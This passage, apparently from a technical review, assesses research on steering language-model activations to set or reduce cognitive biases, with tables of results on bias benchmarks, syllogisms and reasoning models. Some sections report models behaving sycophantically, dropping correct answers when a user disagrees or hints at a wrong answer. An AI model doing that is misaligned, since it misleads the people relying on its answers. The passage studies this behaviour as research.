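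Liu and colleagues used linear control to create five users with different levels of the bandwagon effect. As expected, users with a higher level picked up more of the negative mood. For comparison, they told four other users that they had "no", "little", "some" or "much" bandwagon effect. The results for these four overlapped and had no stable order.

This is the best evidence that CoBRA changes more than questionnaire answers. Liu and colleagues built the steering direction from scenarios with five answers each, and none of the answers is about writing gloomy posts. If the direction only made the model more likely to choose "I completely agree", it would be unlikely to affect the mood of a post.

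But the range of settings was narrow. The five users had index scores between 2.55 and 3.13, a span of 0.58 on a scale of 4, and even the least biased was above the midpoint. By the 0.5 margin used in the temperature and reasoning tests, nearly all of these users would count as equivalent. Such small differences in the index still produced visible differences in the posts, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown how a user set to 0.5 or 1.5 would behave.

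The comparison is also weak because CoBRA's prompt with a percentage had already worked much better than adverbs on the questionnaires. Testing that prompt here would have shown whether changing the activations adds anything. Another useful check would be to give the users a feed with no negative posts. If users with higher settings still write gloomier posts, the vector has changed the general mood of their writing and not only their response to others.

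A simulation like this can't confirm that people catch moods from one another, because the experimenters gave the simulated users a tendency to follow others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that such simulations can suggest and test hypotheses but are not evidence about how people's minds work.

The CoBRA paper also lists practical limits. No social scientist outside the project has taken part in a usability study, though one is planned. CoBRA controls only one bias at a time, whereas a realistic user of a social network might follow the crowd, trust experts and avoid unwelcome articles all at once. Adding a vector for each bias might not work, because the directions can overlap. If one bias has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8), adding one unit of the second also adds 0.6 units of the first. Researchers might also tune a bias to get the result they want, and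 the paper warns that others could use CoBRA to build agents for propaganda.

### Do models act as they answer?

Most of CoBRA's items have the model state what it believes or would do, as a personality questionnaire does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' statements of this kind predict their behaviour. It gave twelve models two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (such as agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

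The models then did tasks that measure behaviour. One task measured risk-taking by asking them how many cards to turn over when good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when they saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that studies of people predict, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, at 82 percent.

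In another experiment, closer to steering, Han and colleagues told the models to play an agreeable character, then measured how well self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy each revealed that instruction. The prompt greatly changed how the models described themselves but had little effect on how they responded to disagreement. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was playing the character by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. With other descriptions of the character, the figure for sycophancy ranged from 0.95 to 1.38.

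The questionnaire and the task may measure different things, since an agreeable person doesn't have to give up a moral opinion. CoBRA's prompts are a closer match because they name the bias itself, but two later studies suggest that a closer match isn't enough. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into practical scenarios and compared 25 models' answers to both. The self-reports were still poor predictors of what the models chose in the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality traits with traits drawn from the way models behave. Self-reports tracked behaviour for only one of these traits, wordiness.

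*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to questionnaires. When the questions were detailed and the questionnaire and task were in the same session, models' self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but survived for honesty and for a test of implicit associations. The link may be stronger within a session because the model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. A simulated person who fills in a questionnaire in one session and joins a social network in another couldn't do this.

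None of these four studies tested activation steering, but Han and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to change behaviour where prompts fail. A steering vector stays in place from one session to the next, so it doesn't depend on the model having access to its earlier answers. To test whether it changes behaviour, a researcher could use a vector to set a model to several levels on CoBRA's article item, give it a search task like Xiao and Yu's at each level, and count how often it opens documents that contradict its hypothesis.

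## Can steering make a biased model answer correctly?

CoBRA lets the researcher choose the target score. If the aim is correct answers, the right answer to each question sets the target, and steering too far causes the opposite error. Suppose a model reads a story about two party guests, one of them foreign, and is asked which was rude, though the story gives no clue. A model that names the foreign guest is relying on a stereotype. Steering might make the model reply "can't be determined" every time, even when the story describes one guest insulting the host. A test made up only of stories without clues would miss this error and give the model a perfect score.

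### Four families of bias

In CogBias, Huang and colleagues sort biases into four families and take the questions for each from an existing dataset. The judgement questions are management decisions from Malberg and colleagues' dataset. In the information-processing questions, the model compares two AI-written answers, shown in both orders. The social questions resemble the party story, and the response questions come from opinion surveys. The table shows how three models did without any attempt to reduce their bias.

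| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Average shift caused by the trigger | −4.3 points | −7.7 points | −2.7 points |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct when the story gives no clue | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | First option chosen (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

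The judgement shifts look small partly because they are averages over 30 biases, in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out. About 20 percent of individual answers moved by more than ten points.

Some of these shifts may not be errors. In one example, the model estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The version with the trigger adds that a competitor's similar line recently raised its market share by 25 percent, which is relevant evidence and might lead a sensible manager to raise the estimate. CogBias's definition of bias requires a correct answer, but nobody can compute one here, so the judgement score treats the model's answer without the trigger as correct.

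### When a warning helps

The simplest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. For judgement questions, Huang and colleagues told the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average. It rose from 17.7 to 24.3 percent for the framing effect, but fell from 42.8 to 21.8 percent for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Huang and colleagues suggest that the warning interferes with useful rules of thumb. The scoring may also contribute to the drop, because if a warning changes a model's answers in general, fewer of them will match its earlier answers, even if the new ones are better.

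Warnings raised accuracy on the social questions by 5.9 points and made almost no difference to information processing. The largest improvement, 40.5 points, was in the response family, where the score is

position independence = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

and p is the share of answers that choose the first option. A model that chooses it 78 percent of the time scores 0.44. The formula gives a perfect score when p is 50 percent, but many of the questions have more than two options, so a model with no preference for any position would choose the first one 36.8 percent of the time. That model would score only 0.74, less than one that still favours the first option somewhat.

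The improvement may also have a cause other than the warning. In the printed example, a question about living standards, the original version lists "Get better" first. The other version adds the warning that the options are in random order, but it also moves "Get better" to the end. A model that always answers "Get better" would choose the first option in the original and the last option in the other version, even if it had no position bias.

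### What is in the steering vectors?

Huang and colleagues took their steering vectors from the matched lines of guidance described earlier, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. Probes distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent.

Probes for three of the four families were near-perfect in most layers, and the best layer for Llama's social probe was layer 2 of 80. With the first set of prompts, success in such an early layer was a warning sign. Huang and colleagues print one pair of guidance texts for each family. If every task in a family used the same pair, a probe could succeed just by telling two fixed texts apart. Testing it on new wordings of the guidance would reveal this, but testing it on new tasks wouldn't.

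The pair for information processing has a more basic problem because both texts are about vivid events that are easy to remember, while the test measures whether the model favours the answer it sees first. The text meant to encourage the bias also ends by warning that such events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are". The resulting vector may therefore capture the difference between two warnings about memory.

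### Does the direction matter?

Huang and colleagues subtracted the vectors at strengths from 0 to 3 in three early layers of each model, with 100 test questions per family. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent.

As a check, they also tried 100 random vectors of the same length at a strength of 1.5. The table shows how far each kind of vector lowered the bias score, in percentage points:

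| Family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 12.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Information processing | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Social | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Response | 13.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant. Huang and colleagues write that the learned vectors "consistently" do better, but the random ones were slightly ahead in three of the eight comparisons. A vector learned from one family also lowered the score almost as much on the other three families (13 points on average) as on its own (14 points). The researchers accept in their appendix that these results are consistent with a general disturbance of the model, which seems the best explanation. The experiment shows that pushing the activations in almost any direction lowers the score, but not that the researchers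 found a direction specific to a bias.

Steering that disrupts the model can lower the bias score without improving the answers, because any answer that doesn't meet the definition of a biased one counts as zero. In an early trial with steering strengths between 3 and 8, the bias score fell to zero for every family in both models. Huang and colleagues also report that in these early trials, accuracy on simple factual questions fell to zero at strengths of 1 and above. CoBRA's check that the model still gives usable answers would be useful here.

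### The cost to other abilities

Huang and colleagues later ran 25 tests of other abilities, including medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. They conclude that Llama's abilities were almost unaffected. However, they used much weaker steering for these tests than for most of the headline reductions in bias:

| Model and family | Strength for the 26–32% reduction | Strength in the ability tests | Bias reduction at that strength | Average change in ability |
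|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

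So the results don't show that either model can lose a quarter of its bias and keep its other abilities. Llama's small losses in ability came with bias reductions of only 5 to 9 percent. Steering Qwen against judgement biases reduced its bias by 13.5 percent, but lowered its scores by 19 points on average and by 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge.

The averages may also understate the damage, because some scores were already too low to fall much. Llama scored 0.5 percent on one test and 3 percent on another before any steering, and both models scored zero on a third, probably because of format problems.

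### Can two models' directions be compared?

Huang and colleagues compared the vectors from Llama and Qwen using cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The average between the two models was 0.01. Their bias scores still fell in similar ways as steering strength increased, with a correlation of 0.62. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models represent bias differently but may share a "functional organization".

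The cosine can't support the first part of this conclusion, because the positions in an activation vector have no shared meaning across models. In the toy model from the beginning, the first number was the score for the wrong answer and the second was the score for the correct one, so (1, −1) pointed towards the wrong answer. Suppose a second toy model works identically but stores the correct answer's score with its sign reversed. Its direction towards the wrong answer is (1, 1), and the cosine between (1, −1) and (1, 1) is zero, although both directions have the same effect in their own models.

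The activations of these models have 8,192 dimensions, so two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. The measured cosines for three of the families are in that range, and the fourth is 0.04. One would expect these values whether the models represent the bias in the same way or in completely different ways. The same is true of Huang and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on one model performs at chance on the other.

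The correlation is also weak evidence, because both models' bias scores fall as steering gets stronger, and any two falling curves will be correlated. Random vectors lower the scores about as much as learned ones, so they would probably produce a similar correlation.

To compare the models properly, a researcher could give both the same texts and learn a transformation from Llama's activations to Qwen's. The researcher could then apply that transformation to Llama's vector and test whether the result works better in Qwen than a random vector does. Huang and colleagues are right that in practice each model needs its own vector, since copying the numbers directly would be meaningless.

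### One syllogism, four ways

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and logic alone settles this, so unlike a forecast about cleaning products it has a correct answer. A content effect occurs when someone judges the argument by whether its content is believable instead. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested for it by crossing validity with believability. An argument about roses shows the four combinations:

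| Argument | Correct verdict | Verdict from believability |
|---|---|---|
| All flowers need water. All roses are flowers. So all roses need water. | Valid | Valid |
| All flowers need petrol. All roses are flowers. So all roses need petrol. | Valid | Invalid |
| All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers. | Invalid | Valid |
| All flowers need water. All cats need water. So all cats are flowers. | Invalid | Invalid |

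The third argument has the same invalid form as the fourth, where the mistake is obvious, but its true conclusion makes it tempting to accept. A model that judges only by believability gets the first and last arguments right and the middle two wrong.

Valentino and colleagues generated about 16,000 arguments by filling 24 logical forms with words from a dictionary database, and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their content effect score averages the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments with the gaps between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable. A weakness of this score is that a model that calls every argument valid gets the same result as one that judges only by believability, although content has no influence on the first model. Both models get half the arguments right, with the same accuracy on believable and unbelievable arguments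 and a gap of 100 points between valid and invalid ones at each level of believability.

### A fixed push

Valentino and colleagues computed a steering vector by taking the average activations for training arguments the model judged correctly and subtracting the average for those it judged wrongly. This avoids the main problem with CogBias's guidance texts, because the labels depend on the model's answers. The researchers added αv at the last token, in the third quarter of the layers, where validity and believability were easiest to decode with probes. The table shows each model's results at its best steering strength, without worked examples in the prompt.

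| Model | Accuracy before and after | Content effect before and after | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% → 77.8% | 17.5 → 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 | 0.3 |
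| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% → 85.3% | 7.1 → 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

The content effect fell in six of the eight models. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no steering strength did better than no steering.

Valentino and colleagues define the best steering strength as the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. This ratio can rise even when accuracy falls. With worked examples in the prompt, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6 to 30.7 percent, but it reduced the content effect by a slightly larger proportion, so the result counts as an improvement by this measure.

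The negative strengths in the table are surprising because the vector points towards the activations behind correct answers, yet Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best when steered away from them. The vector may capture a general lean towards one verdict. If a model calls nearly every argument invalid, most of its correct answers are about invalid arguments and most of its wrong ones are about valid arguments. The vector then points towards invalid arguments, and adding it would make the model reject even more valid ones.

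This fits what Valentino and colleagues found when they varied the steering strength. Negative values generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values on invalid ones. The vector therefore partly controls how readily the model answers "valid", and steering too far in either direction creates the opposite error.

A toy example shows why a fixed push of this kind has a limit. Suppose a model computes a margin for each argument and answers "valid" if the margin is above zero. Validity adds or subtracts 1, and believability adds or subtracts 2.

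| Argument | No steering | Fixed push of +2 | Fixed push of −2 | Push chosen by validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Valid, unbelievable | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Invalid, believable | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −3 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Correct | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A fixed push corrects one of the two errors and leaves the other. A push of +4 would make the model call all four arguments valid, so it would again get only two right. No single value works for all four, because a fixed push moves every margin by the same amount and doesn't change how much believability affects the answer. In a real model, the later layers transform the altered activations, so a fixed vector may do more than shift every margin equally.

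### Choosing the push for each argument

Valentino and colleagues therefore tried conditional steering, which chooses the sign of the push separately for each argument. The researcher still sets its size. The simpler of their two methods, CAST, averages the activations for valid training arguments and for invalid ones, and checks which average the new argument resembles more. K-CAST instead finds the individual training arguments whose activations are most similar to the new one and takes a majority vote on whether they are valid. It then steers with

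h′ = h − ŷαv

where ŷ is 1 if the vote is "valid" and −1 if it is "invalid".

They tested both methods on the two models that didn't improve with fixed steering. K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 percent, while CAST raised it to only 81.0 percent. K-CAST also cut the model's content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. In Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, but CAST lowered the content effect from 7.1 to 4.4 and K-CAST to 5.2.

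The models' answers improve, but this doesn't show that the models reason better. The vote estimates whether the argument is valid, using training examples labelled with the correct verdict, and the push then moves the model towards that estimate. With a strong enough push, the model's accuracy would equal the vote's. Comparing the steered model with the vote alone would show whether the model contributes anything. The result does suggest that Llama's activations contain information about validity that the model doesn't fully use when it answers without steering.

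In a paper published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, Valentino and colleagues checked three models for side effects under fixed steering. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. On English text it rose by 2.0 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.6 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's perplexity on Chinese text rose by 12.3 percent. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama gained 4 points of accuracy and Qwen gained 2.8, while Gemma lost 10. Gemma also lost 6.4 points on a test of recognizing when formal logic and common sense lead to different conclusions. Gemma had one of the lowest content effects after steering, but it also had the largest losses on these other measures.

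### Replacing the content with letters

Another way to stop believability from influencing the verdict is to remove the content. "All A need B" is neither believable nor unbelievable. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to give a model the activations it would have had if it had read the argument with letters in place of words. They trained a small neural network, which they call an Abstractor, for each of five or six middle layers. It takes the activations from an ordinary argument and predicts a target ĥ based on abstract ones. The model reads the argument once to produce this prediction and a second time with the two mixed:

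h′ = (1 − α)h + αĥ

The strength α runs from 0 to 1 and builds up gradually over the argument, reaching its full value at the last token.

Unlike a fixed push, mixing can reduce the influence of believability. In the toy example, the petrol argument has a margin of −1 in its original form and 1 in its abstract form, where only validity counts. At α = 0.6, the mixed margin is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the model correctly answers "valid". The same strength changes the third argument's margin from 1 to −0.2, so the model correctly answers "invalid". The other two verdicts stay the same.

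Maraia and colleagues score the results with

bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − d)

where d is the difference in accuracy between arguments on which logic and believability agree and those on which they conflict. A model that judges only by believability scores 0, because it gets all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. A model that calls everything valid scores 50 percent. This measure therefore separates two models that Valentino and colleagues' score treats as equal.

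The comparison with other methods covers three models. Fine-tuning used an adapter like those in CoBRA. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were plausible.

| Model | No steering | Abstractors | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
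| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 34.3% |

The last three columns come from the same third of the data, while the first averages all three thirds. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the Abstractors on two models and clearly worse on Mistral. Chain of thought came last on each model, partly because the written reasoning could be swayed by the same beliefs. For example, one model was given the premises that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, with the conclusion that no birds are cows. It called the argument valid. Its reasoning was that a bird can't be a cow because a bird isn't a mammal, but the premises don't include the fact that birds aren't mammals.

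Abstraction alone can't explain the Abstractors' success. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy was only 83 percent when it read the arguments with letters instead of words, but with the Abstractors its accuracy on ordinary arguments was about 15 percent higher than that. This was possible because the training also taught the Abstractors to predict the correct verdict. Maraia and colleagues chose only abstract target arguments that the model had judged correctly and that had the same correct verdict as the original. If the model had misjudged an argument's own abstract version, they substituted a similar one.

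In a separate trial, Maraia and colleagues trained one set of Abstractors for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, and used the correct answer to decide which set to apply. Accuracy was close to 100 percent in six languages, including French and Chinese. They take this to mean that the only remaining difficulty is telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But making that distinction is the whole task, and an intervention that needs the answer to work mostly makes the model say it. Fine-tuning also uses correct answers, so comparing the two is fair. The Abstractors have the advantage that a user can switch them off and get the original model back.

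Steering worked best at partial strength, with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, where perplexity rose by at most 5 percent. At α of 0.8 and above, perplexity rose by more than 10 percent because the predicted activations replaced too much of what the model uses to write fluently.

On a broad test of academic subjects, steering harmed performance more in factual subjects such as geography, biology and history than in algebra and formal logic. This is a direct result of the method. A model has to ignore what it knows about roses to judge the argument about petrol, but it needs that knowledge to tell a gardener why their roses are dying. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the steering on only for suitable tasks, so a person or another program must first recognise when a question is about logic alone.

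## Does a setting carry over to other models, to step-by-step reasoning and to free text?

Suppose a researcher finds that a control coefficient of 0.8 gives a model the framing effect they want on multiple-choice questions. The same setting may not produce that effect in a new version of the model, when the model reasons before it answers, or when the simulated person has to write a post instead of picking a letter. CoBRA's tests of such changes relied mostly on questionnaires. Independent studies have examined each of these changes, but few steered the classic biases.

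### Why the same push has different effects

Even a perfect steering vector wouldn't change every answer by the same amount. With two possible answers, softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, d = z_A − z_B:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose steering moves this difference in a straight line, d = d₀ + kλ, where d₀ is the difference without steering and k is the effect of one unit of λ. With d₀ = −4 and k = 2, the results are:

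| λ | d | Probability of A | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | +10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | +38 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | +38 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | +10 |

The scores change evenly, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Its slope is k × p(1 − p), which is about 14 times greater at 50 percent than at 2 percent. If the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, it never answers A when λ is below 2 and always does when λ is above 2. So a sudden flip in a model's answers doesn't show that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

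The effect of steering depends as much on the model's starting point as on how far d is raised. Raising d by 2 takes a model from 2 to 12 percent on one question, from 50 to 88 on another, and from 98 to 99.8 on a third. A researcher who calibrated on the second question would overestimate the effect on the other two.

Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe how to draw this curve for a real model, using the *CBMAS* framework mentioned earlier in connection with tipping points. They change the coefficient in many small steps and record the score difference at each. They tested only GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019, and their main example was a vector for reassurance. They built it from prompts such as "I'm worried I might fail my exam", followed by a comforting reply labelled A and a cold one labelled B. They then subtracted the activations for choosing B from those for choosing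 A.

They added the vector at one layer and then scored the answers at each later layer by treating that layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. When they added the vector at the bottom layer, the scores changed steeply with the coefficient one layer later, but this effect had mostly faded by the last layer. When they added it at layer 3, the preferred answer at layers 4 and 6 flipped at a coefficient near zero. Random vectors and vectors at a right angle to the learned one left the scores flat.

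A tipping point near zero means that the model was almost undecided before steering, which is where the curve is steepest anyway. The model also doesn't produce its answer at layers 4 and 6. More seriously, the comforting reply was always A, both when Ismail and colleagues built the vector and when they tested it. A vector that simply raised the score of the letter A would produce the same curves, and random vectors would still have no effect. Swapping the labels in half the prompts would show whether this happened. The sweeps are worth copying, but these results are little help in predicting where tipping points lie for a cognitive bias in a modern model.

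### From one model to its close relatives

Huang and colleagues' vectors for Llama and Qwen couldn't be compared number by number because unrelated models don't share a coordinate system, though models that start from the same weights might. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve reasoning transferred to other models in the same family. One of these vectors, added at the last layer, worked mainly by making the response more likely to start with a word like "To" or "Step". An effect that simple probably transfers more easily than a bias.

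Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closer to the question. They studied prompts that hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They computed the difference in activations at one early layer between the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no training as an assistant, and a version fine-tuned for conversation. With that difference added, the base model gave the hinted wrong answer on 87 percent of 120 test items, compared with 78 percent for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction didn't have this effect. The bias carried over more fully than the ability to answer correctly. Without a hint, the steered base model answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for the fine-tuned model.

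Further training can also change how biased a model is without steering. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Hints had a larger effect after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was Tulu-3 70B, whose weights barely changed. Anyone who calibrated a steering coefficient on the earlier version would need to recalibrate it.

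The change can be much larger when a model learns to reason by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's written reasoning. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) measured the probability that models would choose a prejudiced "Criminal" label. It was 0.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 58.6 percent in a sibling distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen 2.5 7B and its distilled sibling, it was 16.4 and 95.7 percent. Lowering the score difference by 2 would cut the Llama sibling's probability to about 16 percent, but the original's by less than one point. These probabilities were read from the models' final layer, and the distilled models might choose differently after writing out their reasoning.

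### When the model reasons before answering

Liu and Sreedhar ran the most direct test of whether bias steering still works after this kind of training, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. They wrote 470 contrastive items in 11 categories, including framing, base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). They scored how often a model gave the lure, the answer that the bias predicts.

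Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the lure on 33.2 percent of the items, and its reasoning-distilled counterpart, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chose it on 25.5 percent. The distilled model still did badly on base rates and conjunctions. The gap was much wider for OLMo-3 32B, where the instruction-tuned version chose the lure 19.6 percent of the time and the reasoning version 0.4 percent. A model can avoid the lure and still be wrong, so Liu and Sreedhar analyse accuracy and the rate of other responses jointly with the lure rate.

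For the steering experiment, they trained a probe on activations from before the model began its response. They then added the probe's direction at a fixed strength while the model generated, using three categories in which the models were still vulnerable. Positive strengths here pointed away from the lure. In Llama, the lure rate fell steadily from 69 percent at a strength of −5 to 31 percent at +5, and no responses were incoherent. An average over many questions can fall smoothly like this even if the answer to each question flips abruptly at a different strength.

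The same kind of intervention had almost no effect in R1-Distill. At layer 31, the lure rate varied by 5 points over the full range of strengths, with no consistent trend as strength increased.

Liu and Sreedhar checked several possible reasons:

- They may have steered the wrong layer. But they tried four, including the one where the probe worked best.
- Distillation may have erased the distinction between biased and unbiased cases. But a probe could still read it from the activations.
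- The push may have come at the wrong moment. Steering only the part of the response that contains the final answer had no effect either, but that push hardly altered the model's predictions about the prompt, so it may have been too weak to test the idea.
- The relevant direction may change as the model reasons. How well a straight-line probe could separate the cases did vary over the course of the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a thinking stage, directions found in one mode didn't carry over to the other. The two modes also use different prompt templates, so Liu and Sreedhar don't treat this as evidence about reasoning itself.

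The strength of the push is another possible explanation for the failure. A push of length 5 is large relative to an activation vector of length 10 but small relative to one of length 100, so the same coefficient may be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that one fixed direction of standard length, which steered Llama, can fail in its distilled counterpart. They leave open whether a calibrated push that changes during the reasoning, or one spread over more layers, would work.

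A probe can find a direction that carries information the model doesn't use in its answer, and pushing along that direction may change nothing. This could explain the failure. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found cases in which a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the output. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found something similar when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received conflicting instructions about, for example, whether to answer in bullet points or a numbered list. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while an average of four separate probes reached 0.530.

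Some steering does work on distilled models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) analysed 500 tasks and found directions in R1-Distill models that control how often they express uncertainty or backtrack on an earlier step. Those vectors came from the models' reasoning, whereas Liu and Sreedhar's came from before the reasoning began. A useful next test would be whether more backtracking leads to fewer lure answers.

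### Does reasoning itself change the setting?

In tests without steering, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that reasoning made no reliable difference to the size of the bias in any model family. If reasoning did reliably remove a bias, a setting calibrated on immediate answers would always be too high once the model reasoned. Kraishan used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, covering six biases, and made 12,350 calls to models including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The bias score, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.03 higher with reasoning than without, and this difference could easily be chance.

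Kraishan could not reliably control how much the models reasoned. He asked for limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79 percent of calls. Only Claude's reasoning stayed within the limit and grew with it, to an average of 620 tokens. Kraishan therefore compared the bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and still found no reliable decline in bias as token use rose.

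Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and the framing effect was reliably reversed. Five items per bias are too few to conclude much about framing or confirmation bias in general, but the results suggest that a researcher can't correct a setting for step-by-step reasoning by subtracting a fixed amount.

Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that how much reasoning helps depends on the kind of question. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, the rate at which it gave in to wrong hints fell from 84 to 10 percent on arithmetic questions, but only from 92 to 64 percent on knowledge questions. Reasoning lets the model redo a sum, but not work out a fact it doesn't remember. By this logic, reasoning should help more on the selection task, which has a solution to derive, than on the disease problem, where the options are arithmetically equal.

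### Inputs that move the wrong way

The effects described so far are averages. Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering can help on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on particular inputs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues found some behaviours couldn't be steered at any layer or strength, and a few shifted in the opposite direction overall. Spurious biases also explained much of the effect on individual inputs.

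A small example shows how reversals can arise. Suppose three pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 0) between biased and control activations. The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), which points towards the bias for questions like the first two and away from it for questions like the third. If adding the vector raises the bias by 20 points on four fifths of the questions and lowers it by 30 points on the rest, the average rises by 10 points, and the reversals can't be seen from the average alone.

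Braun tested what predicts reliable steering, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the example pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector cleanly separated the two kinds of example. Researchers can check both before steering. Separation isn't enough by itself, as the conflicting-instructions study shows. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a direction that works may not be the only one.

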